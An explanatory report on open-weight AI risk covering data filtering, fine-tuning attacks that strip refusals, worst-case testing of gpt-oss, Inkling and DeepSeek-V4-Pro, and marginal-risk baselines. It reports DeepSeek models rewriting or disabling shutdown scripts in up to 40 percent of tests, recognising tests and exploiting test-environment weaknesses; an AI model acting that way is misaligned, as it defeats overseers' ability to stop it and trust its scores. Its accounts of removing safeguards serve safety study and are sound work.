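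The filtered models did no better than chance on biosecurity questions that came without answer options. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading. A model could get 46 percent of the original multiple-choice set right by picking the longest answer, so the team left out the questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on them. An attacker had to teach the filtered models the subject rather than recover knowledge they already had. AISI's researchers now rate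 training-data curation and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights.

The team also trained models on false information about the same subjects. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess.

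### Stronger filters

A filter that drops whole documents removes a lot of harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual medical tokens, so that a model could still learn from the rest of an article. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained on document-filtered data matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, so a developer can use both safeguards together.

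In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a more active method. They removed the most heavily medical fifth of the training text. During pretraining, once every 50 steps, they took a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker then needed to make each model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

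| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the attack took three times as long as with filtering alone for the small model and twenty times as long for the large one. Suppression reduced general ability only a little, but it reduced ability in biology, the harmless subject closest to medicine, somewhat more. Adding unlearning after training helped only slightly at either size.

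These are large improvements on a low base. Two million tokens is roughly the length of sixteen books. The figures for document filtering are thousands of times lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in large part because the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions. Medicine also appears throughout ordinary text, so a document filter is likely to miss more of it. Developers should be cautious about quoting either figure as a measure of how durable filtering is in general.

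### What it costs to undo a filter

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of the attack. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from words, and biologists use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights, and some already exclude viral data from training as a precaution.

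The team trained models of up to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data could restore the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost 47 to 79 dollars.

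Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars, and that reversing the filter would cost less than 100 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test longer attacks, so their results don't show exactly where the protection ends. They agree, though, that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone with the equipment and knowledge to run 100 steps can run thousands more at very little extra cost.

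An attack on a leading open-weight model would cost more. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 15 times as many weights for each token as the *Deep Ignorance* models, so by that measure alone the 50-dollar run would cost around 750 dollars. The actual cost would be higher because the attacker would also need enough chips to hold all 2.8 trillion weights. A larger model might also need more fine-tuning, as the protein models did. Nobody has published a test at this scale, but computing costs alone are unlikely to stop a well-funded group.

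Data may be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data. O'Brien and colleagues think a good set of dangerous training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require real expertise. An attacker with that expertise may not need much help from the model. However, most of the data on viral proteins is already public, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle data is in general.

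Some attackers also lack the skill to fine-tune a model, but that barrier is likely to fall as AI systems get better at engineering. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once a model can help an attacker with the engineering, tamper resistance mainly raises the attacker's costs.

### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

Filtering has another weakness that can be exploited without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, the filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about facts they hadn't learned. Models with circuit breaking resisted the questions even when the prompt included the summary. But every defence failed when the team combined fine-tuning with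 the summaries.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. But people use AI models because models find and combine information faster than people do. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and suspect that the same is true of language models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant for someone planning an attack, even with full internet access. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

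A filter also takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer technique that might reduce this loss. During training, the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, and can then remove that part. One training run therefore produces two models, so the developer could host the complete one for trusted users and publish the other.

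### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering works best on knowledge that comes from a limited number of documents. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology is like this because it rests on specific experimental results, such as which conditions or reagents work. A model cannot easily derive those results from general principles, so if the papers that report them are missing from its training data, it probably won't be able to provide them.

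The protein models offer some support for this. Filtering out one group of viruses mostly affected performance on that group, and training on other viruses did not readily make up for the loss. But further training on proteins that the filter had allowed still recovered part of one lost ability. Thinking Machines calls its idea a hypothesis and warns that a capable model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

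Hacking depends much less on particular facts. To find a flaw in a program, an attacker reads the code, works out what it does, and looks for cases the programmer failed to consider. A programmer fixing an ordinary bug does much the same. A developer could filter hacking manuals and examples of attacks out of the training data, but a model that is good at programming would still have most of the necessary skill. To remove that skill too, the developer would have to give up the model's coding ability, which is one of the main things customers want. Defenders would also lose the model's help in finding flaws in their own software.

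Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this account. Without cyberattack material in its training data, the model still kept about five-sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3 on the company's test of exploiting software flaws. This is one company's test of one model, and a more thorough filter might have reduced the improvement further. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

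Filtering is also a poor way to change a model's general behaviour. In two studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, models trained without toxic and other harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent such behaviour.

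Filtering can also fail in the sciences. Casper and colleagues cite work in which it did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and another study in which it failed for narrow scientific topics. The method seems to work best when a developer removes most of a field and accepts losing some harmless knowledge.

### The gaps that matter most

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing models after release. The problems of hacking and of dangerous information in the prompt seem the most serious for misuse, because better filtering of training data would not solve either. A developer could remove every dangerous biology paper from the training data and still publish a model that finds software flaws and understands those papers when a user supplies them. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that both stops a model from using dangerous information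 in its prompt and survives tampering.

Filtering has also been tested mostly on models far smaller than Kimi K3. The *Deep Ignorance* models had about one four-hundredth as many weights, and most of the other experiments used even smaller models. The evidence so far suggests that filtering has a greater effect on larger models. But larger models may also learn more from the few documents a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering. A developer may discover a filtering mistake only at the end of an expensive training run, and might then have to start again. Filters must also cover many languages, as well as images and other kinds of data.

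Tests of durability are also too narrow. Nearly all of them use fine-tuning, although other known ways of altering a model also weaken its safeguards. Casper and colleagues found that nobody had properly tested tamper-resistant methods against these other alterations, and that no set of tests covered the full range. A safeguard that survives every published test may therefore still fail against an attack its developer never tried.

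Several developers say that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a filter failed because the approach doesn't work or because the developer applied it badly. Developers could publish this information without any new research.

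## Testing a model in the form an attacker would have it

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The result is useful for a hosted model, because customers use the version that the developer tested. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals, train the model further and connect it to other software. Before publishing the weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do after those changes.

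Refusal scores poorly predict how a model will respond to an attacker. In a comparison Thinking Machines published with Inkling, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 98.6 percent on StrongREJECT, a test of how well models resist harmful requests, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.5 percent. Yet Struppek and colleagues got DeepSeek-V4-Pro to comply with nearly every harmful request by manipulating the prompt, without changing the weights.

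Refusals can also hide a model's dangerous knowledge from a developer testing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about zero on questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than human experts, who got roughly 20 percent.

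### How worst-case testing works

Worst-case testing measures a model's dangerous abilities after the tester has removed its safeguards and trained the model to strengthen them. The tester first trains the model to comply with harmful requests, then checks that it is still good at ordinary tasks. Without this check, a model damaged by the training could score low on dangerous abilities and look safer than it is.

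Next, the tester trains the model on tasks that use the dangerous skill. Most of these are harmless stand-ins, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed or solving puzzles from hacking competitions. The tester also gives the model tools that an attacker would have, such as a web browser or a computer for running programs. The tester then scores the model on tests that were not part of its training and compares the results with those of reference models and, where possible, human experts.

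The choice of reference model depends on what the developer wants to know. Comparing the new model with a closed one that the developer has already studied shows roughly how near the new model is to a danger threshold. Existing open-weight models show what an attacker could download anyway, which matters to developers who base their decisions on marginal risk (the risk that a release adds to what people can already do).

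The tester also has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. Many people can get a copy of a model with its refusals removed, but few can give a large model weeks of specialist training. A test that only removes the refusals may therefore greatly underestimate what a well-funded group could do.

If the training works, the tester has a more dangerous model than the one the developer plans to publish, and has to protect it from theft. OpenAI did not release its modified versions of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues gave only a general description of how they made them.

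### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues carried out all of these steps on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not have built a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. To imitate such an attacker, the team used OpenAI's most effective training methods.

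Removing the refusals was easy. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its score on a test of difficult science questions did not drop.

OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" threshold for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model meets it if it gives novices meaningful extra help that allows them to create known biological threats. The team mainly compared against o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable hosted models, which the company had judged below High in both biology and cybersecurity. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 without refusals. Its results gave a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions.

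The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the specially trained gpt-oss did on four biology tests.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with existing open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
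| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in experts' own unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The model did well on written questions but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the team had made training data for that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing.

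These comparisons probably overstate gpt-oss's lead over other open models, because the team did not give the others the same training and tools. When the team compared the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, at least one existing open model matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

OpenAI had already tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by roughly halving the text it used from several biology datasets. This appears to have achieved little. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. But a model may still learn most of what a large dataset contains from half of it, so this is weak evidence against the much stricter filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

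In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on a separate set of professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It did no better than o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests.

The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where completing an attack required a series of steps. They expected that a security professional could solve all five, but every model scored zero unless it received hints. These results show that the models lacked important skills for attacking on their own. The test can't show which model is closest to succeeding without hints, because they all scored zero.

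Web browsing had helped in biology but not in hacking. The model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of its attempts at the puzzles, and browsing produced useful information in only 4 percent. The model usually failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early. Since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on these general skills, a little more training on hacking could not help much.

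An attacker can also have a model try the same task repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts could be practical for someone privately searching a downloaded program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would be much more likely to attract attention.

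The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not substantially advance them. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI also considers available safeguards and how an attack might happen.

The cybersecurity results seem more reassuring than the biology ones. OpenAI thought that its most capable released models were well below High in cybersecurity, but it was already treating one of its other products, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. A model about as good as o3 at biology may therefore have been uncomfortably close to the threshold, and OpenAI did not quantify the gap.

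### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling in July 2026, but published much less about it. The company's main concern was whether the release would add materially to the risk from existing open models. It also considered whether Inkling might make a harmful ability easier to use, since the model accepts images and sound and is designed for customisation.

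The company's internal tests covered the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to apply that knowledge. The company also tested direct requests for harmful content and harmful tasks involving software tools. Another set of tests used text, images and audio in 17 languages and paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar. Such pairs help show whether a model recognizes harmful requests or just refuses anything containing alarming words. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

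Four outside organisations had early access to the model:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and breaches of the developer's rules |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Deception, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

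Thinking Machines reports that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed, or safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models had.

Thinking Machines also ran its weapons and hacking tests on versions of Inkling that it had trained not to refuse. These versions still performed comparably to existing open models. This was the most relevant test for an open release, but it seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training the models to comply but mentions no further training in biology or hacking. If it did none, the test measured only what Inkling could already do once it stopped refusing, and a determined attacker might get more out of it.

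The conclusion is also hard for outsiders to check. Willison (2026) observed in *Inkling* that the model card was much shorter than is usual for American AI companies. The card includes refusal scores but no results from the tests of dangerous abilities. On FORTRESS, a test that uses manipulative requests, Inkling's safety score was 78 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was 36 percent. That difference matters to a business that runs the published version, but the scores don't measure how either model behaves after someone has removed the refusals.

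Two weeks later the company published a smaller model, after similar tests led to the same conclusion, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Inkling-Small has 276 billion weights, compared with Inkling's 975 billion, and its compressed version can run on one Nvidia B300 chip instead of four. It still scored slightly higher than Inkling on several coding tests. More people can afford the hardware to run a smaller model, so it can affect misuse risk even if it is no more capable than one already available.

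### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that also worked on Z.ai's risk framework, to assess the August 2026 version of V4-Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests or interpreting the results. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome.

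Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes an 84-page report on 36 evaluations, of which 16 measured abilities, 13 measured harmful tendencies and 7 measured resistance to attack. The evaluations covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor.

The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than the human comparison group on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences.

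The assessment also shows how much the model's behaviour depended on guardrails, the additional filters a provider can put around it. When Concordia attacked the model with prompts that adapted to its responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

In tests of whether the model would accept being switched off, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. This result concerns loss of control more than deliberate misuse, but it similarly implies that a hosted service can reduce unwanted behaviour that remains in the downloaded model.

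Concordia AI found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests, which may have changed how it behaved, so the 40 percent figure doesn't mean that it would resist 40 percent of shutdowns in ordinary use. The exact instructions can also change the rate a great deal. Blanco (2026) reports in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* that the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested another DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, which disabled its shutdown script in 39 percent of tests when it received only a warning. The rate fell to between 2 and 2.6 percent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

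Concordia ran its tests "without guardrails" through an API, sending requests and examining the responses. Its published summary mentions no fine-tuning. The model therefore still had its refusal training, so these were not full worst-case tests. Concordia checked its logs for refusals that might have lowered the ability scores, but this check cannot show what further training would have added. The findings describe the model as people first download it, including how it responds to manipulated prompts.

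The assessment also appeared more than three months after DeepSeek launched the model, too late to inform the public before release, though it could help users decide what protections to add. Tencent arranged for two outside firms to test its Hy4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

### What testers may miss

Worst-case testing gives a minimum estimate of what an attacker could achieve, although its name suggests a maximum. Getting a model to do something dangerous is good evidence that it can, but if a tester fails, someone else may still succeed with a better method.

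OpenAI's researchers had better training methods than most criminals do, so their study may overstate what an ordinary attacker could get from gpt-oss. But a state agency or large criminal group could gather better data, spend longer on one kind of attack and combine gpt-oss with other models. Published weights also let many such groups work independently for years.

Wallace and colleagues list several things they might have missed. Their training data was fairly small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly basic tools, although other researchers got better results by dividing a hacking task among several AI agents. They also didn't try adding back the biology documents OpenAI filtered out, which might have helped more than the training they used.

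Smaller developers are likely to miss more. A company that can barely afford to train its model may have little money left for specialist data, security experts and a second round of training meant only to make the model dangerous. It could pay outsiders to do the work, but they would need access to the weights before publication and enough time to use them.

The tests can also measure the wrong thing. A model that answers questions about laboratory work may not be able to guide a novice through it, and a benchmark score may not reflect how easily people can adapt the model or how often it makes things up. Concordia found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which can make an ability score misleading.

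### Abilities added after release

Even a perfect test would measure only what people could do with a model at that time. Anyone can later combine the same weights with better software, more useful data or new training methods, without the developer's involvement.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, shows how much a model could change after release. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's new abilities, including much stronger hacking skills, came entirely from further training of GLM-5.2's base, which was already public. If this is right, people who had downloaded that base in June already had most of what they needed to build a much more capable model.

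Attackers could not necessarily have trained GLM-5.3 themselves. Z.ai had experienced researchers, large amounts of computing power and its own training data, which an attacker might have struggled to match. But this made little difference to attackers once Z.ai published GLM-5.3 too, because they could then get the improved model without training it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be a similar case. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* describes the August version as much better at working as an agent than the April preview, with the same model structure. But two models can have the same structure and different weights, so this is weaker evidence than Z.ai's account.

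In the gpt-oss study, by contrast, OpenAI's extra hacking training achieved very little. gpt-oss may have had less unused potential than GLM-5.2, or OpenAI may not have trained it enough. Together, the two cases suggest that a developer cannot assume a short, unsuccessful attempt at further training has found a model's limit. This is especially worrying in hacking, where general improvements in planning and coding can make a model more dangerous even if nobody intends it.

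### Setting a safety margin

To allow for these problems, a developer could publish only if the model's test results are well below the level it considers dangerous. In simple form, the condition is:

$$C_{\text{measured}} + \Delta_{\text{missed}} + \Delta_{\text{later}} < C_{\text{threshold}}$$

Here $C_{\text{measured}}$ is the highest score in worst-case testing, and $C_{\text{threshold}}$ is the score at which the developer considers the model too dangerous to publish. $\Delta_{\text{missed}}$ allows for abilities that a better-equipped attacker could have found at the time. $\Delta_{\text{later}}$ allows for improvements during the years people might still use the weights.

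Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 45, well below the threshold of 60. If a better-equipped attacker could add 5 points and later training could add another 12, the model would reach 62, and the developer should not publish it.

Nobody seems to have a sound way to estimate the two allowances. Even the threshold is hard to express as a score, because OpenAI defines High in biology by how much a model helps a novice, and no test score translates directly into that. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 was a reasonable substitute, but it showed only that gpt-oss was below o3, which was itself an unknown distance below the threshold.

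DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 shows the same difficulty. Besides requiring tests without guardrails, it says that a model which matches the best closed models in an area of risk needs an internally recorded safety margin before DeepSeek can publish the weights. The whole industry still has to work out how to quantify that margin, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. Expert judgement may be the best method available, but outsiders can't tell whether the experts allowed for a small improvement or for a case like GLM-5.3.

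Developers could start by applying the best current tools and training methods to weights they published a year ago, then comparing the results with their pre-release tests to measure how much the models have improved. Doing this for many models would give a rough range for $\Delta_{\text{later}}$. It would not predict a breakthrough, but it would be better than assuming that a model's abilities stay fixed.

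The margin should probably be larger for hacking than for biology, because hacking ability is harder to filter out and could improve with further training in ordinary software work. Developers could also retest published models whenever training methods improve substantially, and warn defenders if one turns out to be dangerous.

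## Judging the risk that one more release adds

Worst-case testing shows roughly how dangerous a model could become, but a developer also needs to know how much difference publishing it would make. A model that helps attackers write malicious software adds little if they can already download another that does the job just as well. Marginal risk is the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

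$$\text{marginal risk} = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{release}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid \text{no release}]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success causes.

### What each side of the comparison includes

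The "no release" term covers everything attackers can already use, including existing open models with their safeguards removed, hosted models (allowing for how often people get past the controls), search engines and ordinary hacking tools. It also covers existing defences, such as spam filters, software updates and the police.

The "release" term covers all of this plus the new model, in the form an attacker would use. It should also account for changes in defence, because defenders can download the model too. The table uses invented numbers for one kind of attack on businesses and assumes that each successful attack causes $1 million in damage.

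| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 200 | 5% | $10.0 million |
| Release, defences unchanged | 220 | 6% | $13.2 million |
| Release, defenders use the model too | 220 | 4.5% | $9.9 million |

The marginal risk is $3.2 million a year if defences stay the same, but slightly below zero if defenders make good use of the model. The release could also increase harm at first and reduce it later, if businesses take months to fix the flaws that the model helps people find.

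The risk that a release adds should be stated as an amount of harm rather than a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

The usual method for analysing marginal risk comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security and worked through its six steps for two kinds of misuse.

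| Step | Searching software for flaws automatically | Altering images of real people to make them sexual |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have | Individual hackers, small groups and states | People who target acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk that exists without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; a bot on Telegram had made more than 100,000 images |
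| 3. Describe the existing defences | Several layers of security, defenders' own scans, rewards for people who report flaws | Social media platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removal |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding at this with open models | Vast numbers of images; fine-tuned models can depict a chosen person and need little skill |
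| 5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk | AI can also improve the tools defenders use | Models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but platforms can act against tailored models and images |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and AI does not sharply shift the balance towards attack | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

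The February 2024 assessment rated the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The first rating is now outdated, since open models can exploit most of the flaws in Moonshot's test. But the sixth step still helps, because readers can see which assumptions to check again.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Four of the seven, on targeted email scams, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biology study had found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

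The researchers concluded only that these studies could not show an increase in risk by themselves, not that the studies were wrong. The studies could not rule out an increase either. A developer that cites missing evidence as a reason to publish is therefore also making an assumption, and should state it under the sixth step.

The framework was not meant to decide whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release, or for measuring what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also covers only risks that people have already identified.

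### Why developers favour this test

Comparing two models is much easier than estimating the total risk from either. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for calculating their probability. But a developer can run its own model and an existing one through the same tests. This is especially practical when the existing model has open weights, because the developer can download it and test both models with their safeguards removed.

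The comparison also helps keep restrictions proportionate to the risk. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects almost nobody and keeps researchers and businesses from using it. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this reasoning when it published Inkling, and OpenAI used it for gpt-oss alongside a comparison with its own hosted model.

Companies also have a commercial reason to judge risk relative to competitors' models. Safeguards and delays cost money, and a company that accepts them while its competitors don't may lose customers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to this relative risk. DeepSeek's policy of December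 2026, which calls for a safety margin when a model matches the best closed ones, also depends partly on what others have built.

### How small steps add up

Suppose every developer agrees that a new release may score no more than 5 percent higher than the strongest existing open model on some test of dangerous ability. If the strongest open model initially scores 1 and each release uses the full allowance, the highest score after $n$ releases is $1.05^n$.

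| Releases | Level compared with the previous release | Level compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.63 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 2.65 |

Nobody has broken the rule, and no single step looked large. If the developers together published one such model a month, the level would double in 15 months.

The level in this example is a test score, so harm wouldn't necessarily rise 2.65 times too. Harm might barely change for ten releases and then jump with the first model that can complete an attack without expert help, even though its developer would see only another 5 percent increase in the score.

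Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how the rule might apply to a real model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's hacking test, so a 5 percent allowance would permit a score of up to about 90 percent. K3.1 Pro would pass easily with 81 percent, while the version trained with cyberattack material would narrowly fail with 90.5 percent. The rule would therefore have given Moonshot a reason to remove the material, but it would not have limited the much larger improvement since K3.

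The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this accumulation to the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to a boil. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially, and rejects justifying an open release by comparing it with the previous one.

A rule with no allowance would stop the drift in principle, since no release could exceed the strongest open model. But tests are imprecise, and a developer is more likely to publish a model that scored too low by chance than one that scored too high. The level could still rise, but more slowly.

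Risk can also accumulate when no model is more capable than the others. Suppose three companies publish equally capable models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that attackers would have had the same help from the other two, so each finds a marginal risk near zero, even if the three releases together have created a serious new danger. Meta's 2025 framework was vulnerable to this problem because, according to Williams and colleagues, a model met the framework's critical threshold only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without that model.

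Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same fatal disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

### Who chooses the baseline

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the baseline moves and that each company is free to choose its own. They accept that OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss may seem sensible, but say it rests on a moving target and an internal framework, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The next developer could then include those models in its baseline of what was already available.

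The choice of baseline can decide the result. The table illustrates this with invented scores for a new model that gets 60 on a hacking test.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10 | 50 |
| The developer's previous model | 45 | 15 |
| The strongest open-weight model | 58 | 2 |
| The strongest hosted model | 70 | None |

A developer that wants to publish could pick either of the last two. Comparing with the hosted model would be particularly misleading, because the provider's controls limit how much of that model's ability attackers can use. The strongest open model is usually the fairest guide to what attackers would have otherwise.

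A developer could also count models it expects competitors to publish soon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

OpenAI has used more than one baseline. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures its High threshold in biology against the tools available in 2021, but it also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

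A moving baseline accounts for the stronger models that are already public and that attackers can use. A developer that ignores those models will overestimate how much its own release would change. But a small marginal risk doesn't prove that the total risk is acceptable, so a developer needs to consider both. The main alternatives to a moving baseline are ways to track the total.

### An absolute threshold

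A developer could set a fixed level of dangerous ability above which it will not publish weights, whatever others have released. Even if each release adds only a little dangerous ability to the last, a long series of them would eventually reach that level.

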